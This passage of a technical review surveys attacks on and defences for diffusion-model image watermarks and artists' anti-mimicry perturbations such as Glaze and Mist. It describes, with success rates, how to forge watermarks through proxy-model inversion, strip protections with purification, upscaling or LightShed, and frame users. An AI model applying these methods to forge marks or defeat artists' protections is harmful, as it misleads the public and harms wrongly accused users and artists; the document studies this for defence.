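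Quality scores can fail to reflect both changes in content and visible damage. SHIFT's claim to the best quality rests on FID and a score for how well the picture matches its prompt, but a picture of a different dog on a different beach could do well on both. DRIFT uses a stricter test, comparing the output with the original. However, Iqbal found that even LPIPS scores did not reflect obvious damage, especially in faces, where a score of about 0.15 went with considerable distortion. DRIFT's best version averaged 0.154 on a mixed set of images, so it may not be good enough for portraits.

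Most of the detectors could not adapt. A provider that knew of DRIFT could train its inverter on regenerated images, as Yang and colleagues did with compressed and blurred ones, but nobody has reported trying this. The training would help only if some information about the noise survives regeneration. When Wu and colleagues retrained detectors on images edited with FLUX.1 Kontext, the detection rates hardly changed.

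DRIFT, SHIFT and the main PGID tests also all use an old model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, released in 2022. Newer generators give attackers a better tool for redrawing pictures, but they also make larger images, which can help the defender. A 1,024 by 1,024 pixel picture would have a latent with four times as many values as a 512 by 512 one, so Gaussian Shading could repeat each of its 256 bits 256 times instead of 64. If an attack left only 53 percent of the signs correct, the majority vote would recover about 83 percent of the bits instead of 68. This assumes that regeneration damages each value equally at both sizes, which none of these studies measured.

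## Forging a watermark from a single marked image

Attackers can forge a provider's watermark in a real photograph so that it appears to be AI-generated. *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (Müller, Lukovnikov et al., 2024) illustrates this with a photograph of the moon landing that carries the watermark from a user's generated picture of a diving cat. Attackers can also make an offensive picture that carries another user's watermark, so that the provider blames that user.

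Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reject and Report* that forgery adds to the "liar's dividend", the benefit people get when they can dismiss genuine evidence as fake. When press agencies and camera makers mark authentic photographs, a forged mark could instead make a fake look real, as Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models*.

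Older forgery methods require more from the provider. The averaging attack uses thousands of images with the same mark, and it fails against Gaussian Shading if the provider changes the key for every image. Another method blends a marked picture of pure noise into a photograph, but the attacker has to request that picture from the provider, so a mark that identifies users also identifies the attacker's account. The attack by Müller and colleagues needs only one marked image, which can be one that somebody else posted online.

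### Copying the noise through another model

Watermarks in the starting noise were supposed to be safe as long as the provider kept its model secret, because reading or copying the mark requires inversion. Müller and colleagues showed that a different model can often do the inversion well enough. The attacker runs the marked image backwards through a proxy model and gets a rough copy of its starting noise. There are two ways to use this copy:

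- Reprompting generates a new picture from the copied noise, with a prompt of the attacker's choice.
- Imprinting starts from an existing photograph and searches for a small change that makes it invert to nearly the same noise.

Copying the noise also copies any watermark in it, so the attacker doesn't need to find the rings or decrypt the payload. Cao and colleagues describe reprompting as a replay of the watermark, which works because the mark is in the noise and doesn't depend on what the picture shows.

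Müller and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the proxy against four other models, including their own version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 retrained on anime. They imprinted marks on 100 photographs per model and reprompted 1,000 marked images per model. The table shows how often the provider's detector accepted the forgeries when imprinting ran at its longest setting. The detector's false positive rate was one in a million for Gaussian Shading and one in a hundred for Tree-Ring.

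| Provider's model | Gaussian Shading, imprinted | Gaussian Shading, reprompted | Tree-Ring, imprinted | Tree-Ring, reprompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anime version of SD 2.1 | 100% | 98.3% | 100% | 89.6% |
| SDXL | 100% | 99.5% | 99% | 96.8% |
| PixArt-Σ | 96% | 93.4% | 84% | 87.5% |
| FLUX.1 | 95% | 65.6% | 23% | 12.8% |

In a simulated service with 100,000 users, every forged Gaussian Shading mark that the detector accepted was also traced to the wrongly accused user. Müller and colleagues describe reprompting against Gaussian Shading as nearly perfect on all four models, which overstates the result for FLUX.1. The success rate on that model rose to 88 percent when they made several forgeries from each marked image and counted a success if any of them passed. An attacker without the detector would not know which forgery had passed, though posting all of them might be enough to do harm.

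Imprinting visibly changes the photograph. At the longest setting, the pixel error was about 10 percent of the brightness range and LPIPS was around 0.25, well above the 0.15 at which Iqbal found considerable distortion in faces. The shortest setting reduced them to about 7 percent and 0.12, but only 26 percent of Gaussian Shading forgeries and 7 percent of Tree-Ring forgeries passed on FLUX.1. Attackers can make the damage less obvious by leaving faces and lettering untouched. Reprompting doesn't require preserving an original photograph, so it is the more practical way to blame a user for a harmful picture.

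The same search can remove a mark by pushing the image towards the opposite noise. At its longest setting, it erased Gaussian Shading from every image and left Tree-Ring detectable in at most 14 percent. PGID was designed to undo this removal attack.

The attack works between models because their latents are more alike than their separate training would suggest. Müller and colleagues tried reprompting with models that share Stable Diffusion's architecture but were trained from scratch on different images. Watermarks still transferred well between them. The attack worked better when the two models' encoders and decoders behaved more alike, which may explain why FLUX.1, with a very different autoencoder, was the hardest target. The correlation does not prove that the autoencoder is the cause, since FLUX.1 also has a different denoiser.

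### Why a stricter threshold does not help

Müller and colleagues found that, on two of the models, a provider could not separate forgeries from genuine marked images by demanding a closer match. They compared forged images with genuine ones after ordinary changes such as compression, added noise, slight rotation and cropping, and the scores overlapped. Genuine images with scattered black and white pixels, for example, matched the key about as well as forgeries did. Some forgeries even scored as well as unaltered genuine images.

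The noise a detector recovers from a forgery resembles a damaged copy of the original noise, and detectors accept damaged copies so that watermarks can survive editing. Gaussian Shading needs only about 53 percent of the signs to be right, so a genuine image can still pass after heavy compression, but so can a forgery with nearly half the signs wrong.

### How accurate a forgery has to be

Two studies use rate-distortion theory to ask how closely a forger can copy the noise. This theory, which Claude Shannon developed, relates the amount of information someone has about a signal to the error in their reconstruction of it. *On Forging Semantic Watermarks in Diffusion Models*, presented at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, argues that a mismatch between the proxy and the provider's model always leaves some error. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks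 in Black-Box Settings*, express the same idea as a lower bound:

D_min(R) ≥ D_irr + σ² × 2^(−2(R − I))

Here D_min is the smallest squared error the forger can reach, R is the number of bits of information the forger has about each noise value, and σ² is the variance of the noise. D_irr is the error due to the mismatch, and I is a penalty equal to ½ log₂(1 + D_irr/σ²). With a perfect proxy, D_irr and I are both zero, and each extra bit reduces D_min to a quarter of its previous value. With an imperfect proxy, the error never falls below D_irr, however much information the forger has.

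The bound is better understood as a model than as a proven limit. It adds D_irr, a divergence between two probability distributions, to a squared error, which is a different kind of quantity. Lee and colleagues call the framework an abstraction rather than an exact description of inversion.

Their measurements are more useful. They compared the recovered noise with the original, on noise with a variance of 1, so two unrelated arrays would have a squared error of about 2. These are the results for Gaussian Shading when the forger used Stable Diffusion 2.1, with success measured on 100 imprinted photographs at the longest setting they tried:

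| Provider's model | Error in normal inversion | Error through the proxy | Forgeries accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 100% |
| SDXL | 0.43 | 1.24 | 100% |
| PixArt-Σ | 0.48 | 1.25 | 97% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.57 | 1.51 | 94% |
| FLUX.1 | 0.40 | 1.55 | 88% |

The error does have a floor in practice, but most forgeries pass anyway. A rough calculation for SDXL shows why. Suppose the recovered noise has the same spread as the original and both follow bell curves. A squared error of e then means a correlation of 1 − e/2, and the share of matching signs is

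½ + arcsin(1 − e/2)/π

An error of 1.24 corresponds to a correlation of 0.38, at which about 62 percent of the signs match. Because Gaussian Shading stores 64 copies of every bit, its majority vote would recover about 98 percent of the payload, well above the 65 percent needed for detection.

The pseudorandom-code watermark needs more of the noise values' signs to match. If 62 percent match and each parity check covers three positions, only about 50.8 percent of the checks would hold, compared with 50 percent in an unmarked image. That difference is too small for a strict detector that only counts the checks, though the real detector also uses the sizes of the noise values and does somewhat better. Lee and colleagues found this mark much harder to forge when the two models differed. Its lower tolerance for errors is a likelier explanation than the pseudorandomness they credit, because a forger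 can copy the noise without recognising the pattern.

The pseudorandom code hides the watermark from anyone without the key, but it offers little protection against forgery when the proxy model is close to the provider's. With Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the provider's model and version 2.1 or 1.5 as the proxy, Duong and colleagues found that ordinary detection accepted between 89 and 100 percent of imprinted forgeries.

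The workshop paper proposes a measure called CrossRobust to help designers deal with this conflict. It builds on "model specificity", which means that the original model should still read the mark, but forgeries made through other models should fail. This is a better goal than robustness alone for a provider with a secret and unusual model. It doesn't help a provider whose model is public, since the forger can use that model as the proxy.

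### Lifting a post-hoc mark from one picture

An attacker can try to forge a post-hoc mark by copying its pattern from the pixels. Souček and colleagues trained a network to score ordinary photographs higher than copies with artificial waves, lines or noise added. The training used no real watermarks. They then used the network to clean a marked picture, took the difference between the marked and cleaned versions as their estimate of the mark, and added it to another photograph.

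The table covers four schemes, each tested on 100 images. It shows the share of payload bits that each scheme's reader recovered from the forgeries, where guessing would give 50 percent. In the last column, the attacker regenerates the marked picture with FLUX.1 and uses the difference between the two versions as the mark.

| Scheme | Trained network, one marked image | Average of 100 marked images | Regeneration, one marked image |
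|---|---|---|---|
| CIN | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MBRS | 83% | 91% | 83% |
| Video Seal | 83% | 59% | 75% |
| TrustMark | 61% | 61% | 59% |
| Pixel error | 2.7% | 4.9% | 4.7% |

Souček and colleagues report bit accuracy without a detection threshold, but some of their scores would clearly pass a strict one. MBRS carried 256 bits, so a bit accuracy of 65 percent would be enough at a false positive rate of one in a million. TrustMark's 61 percent is much less convincing.

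Video Seal adapts its pattern to each picture, which defeats averaging attacks, but its reader depends little on the picture and accepts a pattern copied from another one. TrustMark's reader probably depends on the picture as well as the pattern, so it reads copied patterns less reliably. Souček and colleagues therefore recommend training readers to reject marks copied from other images.

Other attacks use a diffusion model to learn the mark. *WMCopier* (2025) trains one on the distribution of the target watermark, then transfers the mark to an unmarked image by partly inverting and regenerating it, without knowledge of the watermarking algorithm. Souček and colleagues object that earlier methods of this type require thousands of images with the same payload, which are hard to collect if the payload changes with the user or date. *MetaSeal* (2025) also describes attacks on the detector itself,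 in which the forger adjusts an image until a neural detector classifies it as watermarked. Keeping the detector secret makes these attacks harder but does not prevent copying.

### Testing a suspicious image for forgery

PGID can recover removed marks and also test for imprinted ones. If ordinary detection finds a mark in a suspicious image, the provider runs PGID's cycles of inversion and denoising and checks again. An imprinted photograph started out unmarked and carries only a small added change, so the cycles should remove the mark. In a genuine image, the mark should survive because it influenced the whole picture from the beginning.

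In the main tests by Duong and colleagues, which used 100 forged images per setting, the detector accepted at most 14 percent of imprinted photographs after this treatment. It still accepted 93 to 100 percent of genuine images, depending on the scheme. The results were weaker when the provider's model was PixArt-α. Under the longest attack, the detector accepted 27 percent of Gaussian Shading forgeries and 23 percent of Tree-Ring forgeries, out of 30 images each. For most schemes, the test runs the denoiser about 300 times per image, six times as often as standard inversion.

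Duong and colleagues tested only imprinting. Reprompting should be harder to catch because the forger generates the whole picture from the copied noise, as the provider would, so there is no small added change to remove. Tests by Wang and colleagues support this. The tests also covered a method by Lee and colleagues that compares the recovered noise with the original, over the whole latent or patch by patch. The forger in these tests had the provider's own model.

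| Test | Reprompted forgeries flagged | Genuine images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PGID | 19–40% | 6% of unaltered images with the pseudorandom code |
| Comparison of the whole noise array | 20–24% | 97–98% of blurred images |
| Comparison by patches | At most 21% | At most 4% |

Wang and colleagues have a competing defence, but their results are plausible. PGID's false alarm rate of 6 percent is close to the 7 percent of genuine pseudorandom-code images that Duong and colleagues lost. The noise comparison looked much better in tests by Lee and colleagues, with an AUC usually above 0.99 when the forger's model differed from the provider's. When both used the same model, the AUC for the whole noise array was between 0.92 and 0.98. Editing is again a difficulty because it also changes the recovered noise, so a blurred original can look more suspicious than a careful forgery.

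The noise comparison therefore works mainly against forgers with a poor proxy. It also requires the original noise, which a provider would have to store for every image unless it generated the noise from a key and could rebuild it.

### Tying the mark to what the picture shows

Another approach is to make the mark depend on the picture's content, so that it becomes invalid in a different picture. SEAL and *SemBind* (2026) both do this. *SemBind* trains a network to give nearly the same code to pictures with the same meaning and unrelated codes to others, then combines this code with the signs of the starting noise. If a forger moves the noise to a picture of something else, the code no longer matches and the mark becomes unreadable. When *Beyond Detection* (2026) added content dependence to Gaussian Shading, the share of correct payload bits in forged images fell from 99.7 to 49.6 percent.

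SemBind is not reliable against a forger who has the provider's model. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, it accepted up to 55 percent of imprinted forgeries and up to 46 percent of reprompted ones. When SemBind does reject a forgery, the provider cannot distinguish it from any other unmarked picture, so the provider cannot tell that someone is abusing its mark or which image they copied.

Wang and colleagues' Tripwire-WM keeps the original mark readable and adds a 128-bit hash, a short code that represents the picture's meaning. Gaussian Shading++ and the pseudorandom-code watermark use only the signs of the noise values, so Tripwire-WM stores the hash in the sizes of those values. If the mark is present but the hash doesn't match the picture, the detector reports a forgery.

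To write a 0, the provider leaves the size of a noise value alone. To write a 1, it replaces the size a with

Flip(a) = F⁻¹(1 − F(a))

where F(a) is the share of noise values whose size is below a. The formula swaps small sizes for large ones. A size of 0.32, larger than a quarter of all sizes, becomes 1.15, larger than three quarters of them. Flipping every size would leave their overall distribution unchanged, and flipping a random selection does too. Tripwire-WM first combines the bits with a secret random string so that the selection looks random. Wang and colleagues prove that the result is as undetectable as the original watermark.

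The provider must choose the noise and generate an image before it can compute the image's hash. Tripwire-WM therefore generates a draft image and computes its hash, then generates the final image from noise whose values have the same signs as the draft's but encode the hash in their magnitudes. The two images differ, but they come from the same prompt and should have nearly the same hash.

When the forger had the provider's own model, Tripwire-WM flagged every imprinted forgery and accepted at most 1.8 percent of the reprompted ones. It accepted at least 99 percent of genuine images. The second generation pass roughly doubles the time to produce an image. The provider must also keep the hashing network secret, and there is no cryptographic guarantee that it will stay secret. Some genuine images are too damaged for the detector to read the hash. With the pseudorandom code, this happened to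 2 to 3 percent of the images whose mark was still readable, and the detector labelled them "unverified".

Content dependence gives less protection when the forgery resembles the source. The hash is designed to ignore small differences because the draft and final images are not identical. A forger who wants to discredit a photograph of a flooded street could look for a marked image of a similar street, and the hash might match. Changing one important detail in a generated scene might also leave the hash intact. At the threshold Wang and colleagues set, even unrelated pictures matched 1.4 percent of the time. Duong and colleagues point out that SEAL and similar schemes also remain vulnerable to removal, because an attacker can erase the mark without preserving its link to the content.

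### Stored fingerprints and signed records

A provider could also store a fingerprint of every image it generates and accept a mark only if the image matches the stored fingerprint. The mark would carry a number identifying which fingerprint to check. This could stop both reprompting and imprinting unless the forged image looked much like the original. A fingerprint that records the layout could distinguish between two images of flooded streets.

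Lee and colleagues reject detailed records of this kind because they take too much storage. This objection is weaker for short fingerprints, since a billion of them at 128 bits each would fill only 16 gigabytes. Privacy and access may be larger problems. The provider would have a lasting record of what its users made, and outside checkers would need the database as well as the key. Heavy cropping could also make a genuine image fail the comparison, so the provider would face the same tradeoff between tolerating edits and rejecting forgeries.

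Signed records avoid that choice by requiring an exact match. The provider or camera attaches information about the image's origin and signs it together with the file's contents using a secret key. Someone who copies the starting noise cannot produce a valid signature, even with the provider's model. But screenshots and uploads strip these records from genuine images, so a missing signature is weak evidence that a watermark is forged. *MetaSeal* tries to avoid this weakness by putting content-dependent cryptographic information in the watermark itself.

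A signed record is most useful when someone has added a forged watermark to a photograph. If the camera signed the original, the photographer can produce that file to show that the picture existed without the provider's watermark.

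## Glaze and the washing out of protective perturbations

A signed original can expose a forged watermark, but it does not stop anyone from training a model on the picture. Artists who live on commissions have to post their work to attract customers. With about 20 downloaded pieces and a cheap graphics processor, a forger can fine-tune Stable Diffusion to imitate an artist's style in under 20 minutes. Artists can add protective perturbations to their pictures so that a model fine-tuned on the pictures learns the wrong style.

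The best-known tool of this kind is Glaze, which a group at the University of Chicago released for free in March 2023. By June, artists had downloaded it more than 740,000 times.

### Moving a picture towards another style

Glaze exploits the design of latent diffusion models, which train on the encoder's output rather than on pixels. If the encoder maps a charcoal portrait to nearly the same latent as an oil painting, the model learns an oil painting style, although people still see charcoal.

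In *Glaze*, Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) found that older tools for hiding faces from recognition systems did not stop image generators from copying an artist's style. Those tools push a picture's encoding away from the original in any direction. This is enough against a face recogniser, whose features mostly describe identity. An image generator's encoder has to keep everything needed to redraw the picture, including objects, positions and colours, and a faint change can't shift all of that very far. The change therefore has to shift style alone, but nobody can write down which features make up a style.

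Glaze gets around this with style transfer. An existing model redraws the artwork x in a different style T, such as Van Gogh's oils, while keeping the subject and layout. The encodings of the two versions then differ mainly in style. Glaze looks for a faint change δ, which its designers call a cloak, that moves the original's encoding towards that of the redrawn version:

minimise ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(Ω(x, T))‖ subject to LPIPS(x + δ, x) < p

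Here Φ is the encoder, Ω(x, T) is the redrawn version, and p is the largest visible change allowed, which was 0.05 in most tests. The artist posts x + δ and never publishes the redrawn version. Computing one cloak took 1.2 minutes on a GPU and 7.3 minutes on a CPU.

The target style must not be too close to the artist's own, or the imitations would still pass for the artist's work. Glaze measures the distance between the artist's average encoding and that of each of 1,119 candidate styles, then picks a style at random from between the 50th and 75th percentiles of distance. Shan and colleagues advise artists to use the same target style for all their pictures.

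A cloak can work even if it moves an image's encoding only part of the way to the target style. A generator's output changes continuously with what it has learned, so a partial shift produces a blend of the artist's style and the target style. For example, an imitation of a realistic portrait may be useless if it has thick brushstrokes.

### Other ways to spoil the output

AdvDM has no target style. As Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Can Protective Perturbation Safeguard Personal Data from Being Exploited by Stable Diffusion?*, describe it, the method raises the same denoising error that training is supposed to reduce:

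maximise E‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t)‖² subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ

where z_t is the encoding of x + δ after noising to step t, ε is the true noise, ε_θ is the model's prediction and E averages over random noise and steps. The limit ρ keeps the change faint. Models that learn from such pictures tend to produce chaotic textures instead of a different style.

Mist can combine this approach with an attack on the encoder, which may be why papers describe it differently. Duan and colleagues list it among the methods that raise the training loss. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando and colleagues say that it targets the encoder, as Glaze does. Duan and colleagues also list Glaze among the methods that raise the training loss, which does not match its published formula.

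Anti-DreamBooth aims to stop people's photographs from being used to generate fake pictures of them. It alternates between simulating DreamBooth fine-tuning on the photographs and changing them to raise the resulting model's error. PhotoGuard is meant to prevent a single picture from being edited. It pushes the picture's encoding towards zero, so an editing model gets little information about the picture. Shan and colleagues argue that PhotoGuard is a poor defence against style mimicry because it spreads the visible change across every feature rather than concentrating it on style.

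None of these changes carries a message for a detector to read. The Glaze website states that the cloak "is not a watermark or hidden message". The cloak depends instead on its effect on the forger's model, which the artist does not control. A provider whose watermark is attacked can improve its detector, as Duong and colleagues did with PGID, and recover marks in pictures already in circulation, but an artist has no detector or similar tool to improve.

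### The artists' verdict in 2023

Glaze's success can't be measured by a false positive rate, so Shan and colleagues asked artists to judge it. They recruited 1,156 artists through professional networks, and 151 of them took part in a longer second survey. Participants compared imitations with original works by 13 artists, four living and nine historical, and rated how well the protection had worked. The table gives the share who called the protection successful or very successful.

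| Situation | Rated successful |
|---|---|
| No protection | 4–5% |
| Glaze on living artists' work | 94% |
| Glaze on historical artists' work | 93% |
| A commercial mimicry service, with Glaze | 92% |
| Glaze on only a quarter of the pictures | 87% |
| Forger adds noise or compression before training | At least 87% |
| Forger also repairs the finished imitations | At least 85% |

Over 92 percent of the artists said they would post pictures with this amount of change. About a third would accept a change four times as large, which is plainly visible. Many already posted low-resolution copies or stamped their names across their work.

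In the ratings, an ugly imitation counted as a success for Glaze, even if noise added by the forger had made it ugly. This is reasonable from an artist's point of view, since customers will not buy an ugly copy, but it meant the results depended on how skilfully the simulated forger cleaned up the images. Shan and colleagues also warned that a future attack might overcome Glaze and expose pictures it had already protected.

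### Early purification attacks

By the end of 2023 there were several attempts to turn DiffPure or similar techniques against protective perturbations.

Zhao and colleagues found that ordinary image processing could defeat some protective perturbations. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on photographs of faces and scored its pictures by FID. The score was 120 with clean photographs and 425 with photographs protected by AdvDM, a severe loss of quality. JPEG compression of the protected photographs brought the score down to 130 and blurring brought it to 119, so almost no protection remained. On paintings, FID improved much less, from 251 to between 210 and 219, though another automatic quality score roughly doubled. Designing the perturbation to withstand such changes made little difference.

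The protection also depended on how the forger fine-tuned the model. An improved version of AdvDM doubled FID under one fine-tuning method but lowered it under another, where the model produced better pictures from protected photographs than from clean ones. Both AdvDM and Anti-DreamBooth were weaker when the forger's collection included unprotected photographs.

Compression and blur also damage the picture. Zhao and colleagues therefore developed GrIDPure, which extends DiffPure to large images by cleaning them in sections, using several light passes instead of a single heavy one. It keeps more of the original structure, and they report that, for every protection they tested, Stable Diffusion could learn effectively from the cleaned pictures.

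IMPRESS, another attack from 2023, exploits the fact that a glazed picture changes more than a clean one when it passes through the model's encoder and decoder. It adjusts the picture until the round trip leaves it nearly unchanged. The Glaze team tested the published code and replied within weeks. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) found that IMPRESS left many artefacts in imitations of living artists and of smooth, realistic paintings, and that it blurred even clean artwork. The original tests had used famous painters such as Monet, whose styles the model had already learned. Shan and colleagues also objected that IMPRESS relied on an automatic genre classifier, which labels even a very poor cubist picture as cubist.

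### A user study with a stronger forger

Hönig and colleagues addressed these objections in a test with five historical and five contemporary artists. Acting as the forger, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures per artist, using a standard public script. Five people then compared each imitation with one from a model trained on the same artist's unprotected work. They would prefer the imitation from protected work half the time if the protection had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

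Hönig and colleagues found that raters preferred forgeries from a model fine-tuned on Glaze-cloaked art over forgeries from one fine-tuned on uncloaked art 30 percent of the time, even when the forger made no attempt to remove the cloak. They calculate that the original Glaze study implied a rate of at most 10 percent. They traced the difference to small changes in the fine-tuning script, which they had not designed to defeat Glaze.

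The best of their four cleaning methods was "noisy upscaling", which covers the cloak with random noise and then uses an upscaling model to redraw the lost detail. It raised the median to 40 percent or more for Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. The averages for historical and contemporary artists were 42 and 44 percent, so it did not show the weakness that the Glaze team had found in IMPRESS. Some protection may have remained, since these figures are below 50. When the forger could choose the best of the four methods for each picture, the imitations from protected art beat those from unprotected art, but that comparison favours the forger because the unprotected model was used only once per picture.

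Glaze's designers had also tested upscaling and found it ineffective, but they applied it to the finished imitations, after the model had already learned from perturbed pictures. Hönig and colleagues cleaned the artworks before training. They also found that compressing a picture first, as an earlier variant did, introduced artefacts that the upscaler then magnified.

The judges were paid online workers, because most of the artists Hönig and colleagues approached did not want to take part in a study that exposed weaknesses in the tools. These workers may miss differences that a painter would notice, but they are closer to the people who buy illustrations. Their verdicts on style and on general quality were very similar. The study was too small to support strong conclusions about any one artist. Protection varied widely among the ten artists and seemed strongest for those whose style the model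 imitated badly even from unprotected work.

### The Glaze team's reply

The Glaze team confirmed that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0. Its main technical objection was that the attack discards the artist's own pixels along with the cloak, so removing more of the cloak also removes more of the style that the forger wants the model to learn. According to the team, textured art, faces and high-contrast pictures suffer most, while flat colours and smooth surfaces are easier to clean. The team later added results from the attackers' own code and acknowledged that this code produced better images than the version used in its first assessment.

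The objection is partly valid for heavily textured work, but IMPRESS performed worst on smooth paintings. A forger with both methods can choose whichever works better on the artist's style.

The Glaze team released version 2.1, which was more resistant to noisy upscaling. The team also disputed what it took to be the paper's message, that imperfect protection is worse than none. It pointed out that virus scanners and spam filters are also imperfect, but people still benefit from them while their makers keep up with new attacks.

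### Why an update comes too late

An updated virus scanner protects the files already on a computer, but an updated Glaze protects only the copies that artists post from then on, not those a forger already has. Artists can glaze their old pictures again and replace them on their own sites, but the earlier versions may remain in web archives and private collections. Hönig and colleagues stress that the artist must commit to one perturbation, while the forger can wait for a better attack and choose the method that works. Many of their attack techniques already existed when the protection tools came out, so some pictures may never have had much protection.

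Artists with unprotected work online can still dilute a forger's collection by posting new, glazed pictures. More than 40 percent of the artists with work online told Shan and colleagues that they expected to post over a quarter of their current total every year, and ratings of the protection had stayed high when only a quarter of the pictures were glazed. This helps only if the forger cannot tell glazed pictures from unglazed ones. An outlier detector that Shan and colleagues tried found fewer than 53 percent of glazed pictures, but detectors have since improved.

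Whether an imperfect tool does more good than harm depends on what artists would do without it. Hönig and colleagues worry that false confidence leads people to publish work they would otherwise withhold. In the Glaze survey, about half of the artists who posted online expected to remove pictures or post fewer, and over half of that group thought this would hurt their careers significantly. If an artist has to post anyway, even a weak cloak makes some extra work for a forger. The cloak may also have legal value, since US law prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, though Shan and colleagues call it an open question whether this covers Glaze.

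### LightShed: learning the perturbation from the tool itself

Attackers can use a public protection tool to generate unlimited examples of protected pictures. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used such tools to protect pictures and trained a network to recognise what the tools had added. The network estimates the perturbation in a new picture and subtracts it. Glaze's developers keep its code secret to hinder attacks, but LightShed needs only the program's output.

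LightShed detected 99.98 percent of pictures protected with NightShade, a related tool that tries to make models associate the wrong concepts, and raised no false alarms on clean ones. Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed also works against Glaze, but these figures are for NightShade only. According to the University of Cambridge, people had downloaded Glaze and NightShade almost nine million times by 2025. A reliable detector would let a forger pick out the unprotected pictures and train on them. It would also let a company that respects artists' wishes exclude the protected ones from its training data.

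*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, a 2025 paper, points out that a protective perturbation must be faint, have a large effect on training and survive filtering and purification, even though its designer doesn't know which model someone will later train. A perturbation with a large, consistent effect is also likely to leave a consistent pattern, and LightShed learns such patterns.

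### Newer image models as cleaning tools

In 2026 Pleimling and colleagues showed that an attacker may not need a specialised method. They simply asked general image models such as FLUX and GPT-4o to clean up protected pictures. In one test, they cleaned 100 cat pictures protected with Mist. A separate model then learned the concept from groups of five cleaned pictures and generated new cats, which volunteers compared in pairs.

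The volunteers judged the cats from GPT-4o's cleaned pictures a better match for the concept than those from LightShed or noisy upscaling in 87 to 100 percent of pairs. In more than 80 percent of pairs, they also preferred GPT-4o's cats to those from pictures that had never been protected. They preferred the cats from these unprotected pictures to LightShed's in over 85 percent of pairs.

This is weaker evidence against Mist than it appears. The volunteers showed no significant preference between cats from clean pictures and cats from pictures that still had Mist's protection, so in this test there was little protection to remove. The win over clean pictures suggests that GPT-4o had redrawn the cats in a more typical form, which helps when the aim is to generate a good cat. But redrawing could lose the brushwork of the one painter a forger wants to imitate, as the Glaze team argued about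 noisy upscaling. The two studies also had only 15 and six volunteers.

A separate fine-tuning test gives better evidence that Mist fails. The test used BRISQUE, an automatic measure of distortion that is lower for cleaner images. The score was 60.9 with Mist and no attack. It fell to 29.2 after INSIGHT, an earlier attack that learns from clean reference pictures, and to 22.7 after cleaning with a general image model. Pleimling and colleagues did not test Glaze.

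They also tried to build a perturbation that would survive cleaning by including the cleaning model in the process that computes the perturbation. They tested this with UnGANable, which protects faces against an older kind of image generator, on 17 pictures whose protection they had already removed. The new perturbation survived in only about three of the 17 because the search for a strong one stalled almost immediately.

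Other designers report more success. *BlurGuard* (2025) computes protections for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX and scores each one by its worst result after seven kinds of purification. It beat earlier methods on nearly every measure, but that does not mean an artist could rely on it. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026) includes random purification when training its perturbation generator, but claims robustness only to light purification.

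Even a perturbation that resists cleaning can fail if the forger changes the model instead of the picture. The thesis *Attacks and Defense of Intellectual Property Protection in Diffusion Models* (2025) presents an attack called CAT, which adds small trainable parts to the model so that protected pictures no longer distort what it learns. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026) takes this as a sign that perturbations added by artists offer limited guarantees once the attacker controls the weights. It proposes building the protection into the model's autoencoder before release. Like SafeMark, this requires the cooperation of whoever publishes the model, and forgers can keep using older models that lack the protection.

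### A watermark that appears in the forgery

No one can tell from a spoiled output whose work the forger used, and a user may blame the model. *Watermark-embedded Adversarial Examples for Copyright Protection against Diffusion Models* (Zhu, Takahashi and Kataoka, 2024) introduces a perturbation that makes the artist's name appear in the generated picture.

Their method resembles Glaze with a different target. Instead of a redrawn artwork, the target is a plain image m with the artist's name in white letters on black, and the main loss pulls the two encodings together:

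L_adv = E‖Φ(x′) − Φ(m)‖

where x′ is the protected picture. A trained network produces the perturbation in 0.2 seconds, and adapting it to a new name takes two to three minutes and five to ten pictures. A second network tries to tell protected pictures from originals, which pushes the first to hide its changes.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on paintings by having a latent diffusion model make a mildly altered version of each. In the table, name visibility is the correlation between the lettering and the change the protection caused in the output, where 1 is a perfect match. Precision is roughly the share of generated pictures that resemble the originals.

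| Protection | Name visibility | FID | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 120.7 | 0.85 |
| AdvDM | 0 | 228.2 | 0.03 |
| Mist | 0.09 | 205.8 | 0.04 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 0.31 | 245.5 | 0.03 |

The name and the spoiling effect reinforce each other because one change produces both. The combined method had the highest FID and matched AdvDM's precision, so adding the name did not weaken the protection. But the perturbation is naturally strongest where the letters are, which could make the name visible in the artist's own picture. The training therefore penalises changes in that area more heavily.

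The result is a visible label, not a watermark with a payload, and it works only if a person can read the name. There is no detection threshold or false positive rate. Computing the correlation of 0.31 requires the output from the unprotected painting, which an artist who finds a suspicious picture online would not have.

Purification that restores the picture's original encoding should remove both the name and the spoiling effect, since both depend on the encoding. An artist could instead add a separate, ordinary watermark to a protected picture. The two changes would then share one limit on visible damage, and they might not disappear together. When Pleimling and colleagues ran their cleaning models on watermarks, detection of the pseudorandom-code watermark fell to 26 percent with FLUX. The VINE and Tree-Ring watermarks held up better, with Tree-Ring's still detectable in 79 percent of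 images after FLUX and 68 percent after GPT-4o.

Frequency probably explains part of the difference. Duan and colleagues note that high-frequency protective perturbations often fail because a diffusion model is a denoiser, whereas Tree-Ring and VINE watermarks are concentrated in the low frequencies. Pleimling and colleagues recommend using low frequencies for protective perturbations too. For now, cleaning a picture may remove the perturbation meant to stop a model from learning from it but leave a watermark that identifies its owner.

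## Watermarks in training images and what fine-tuned models keep

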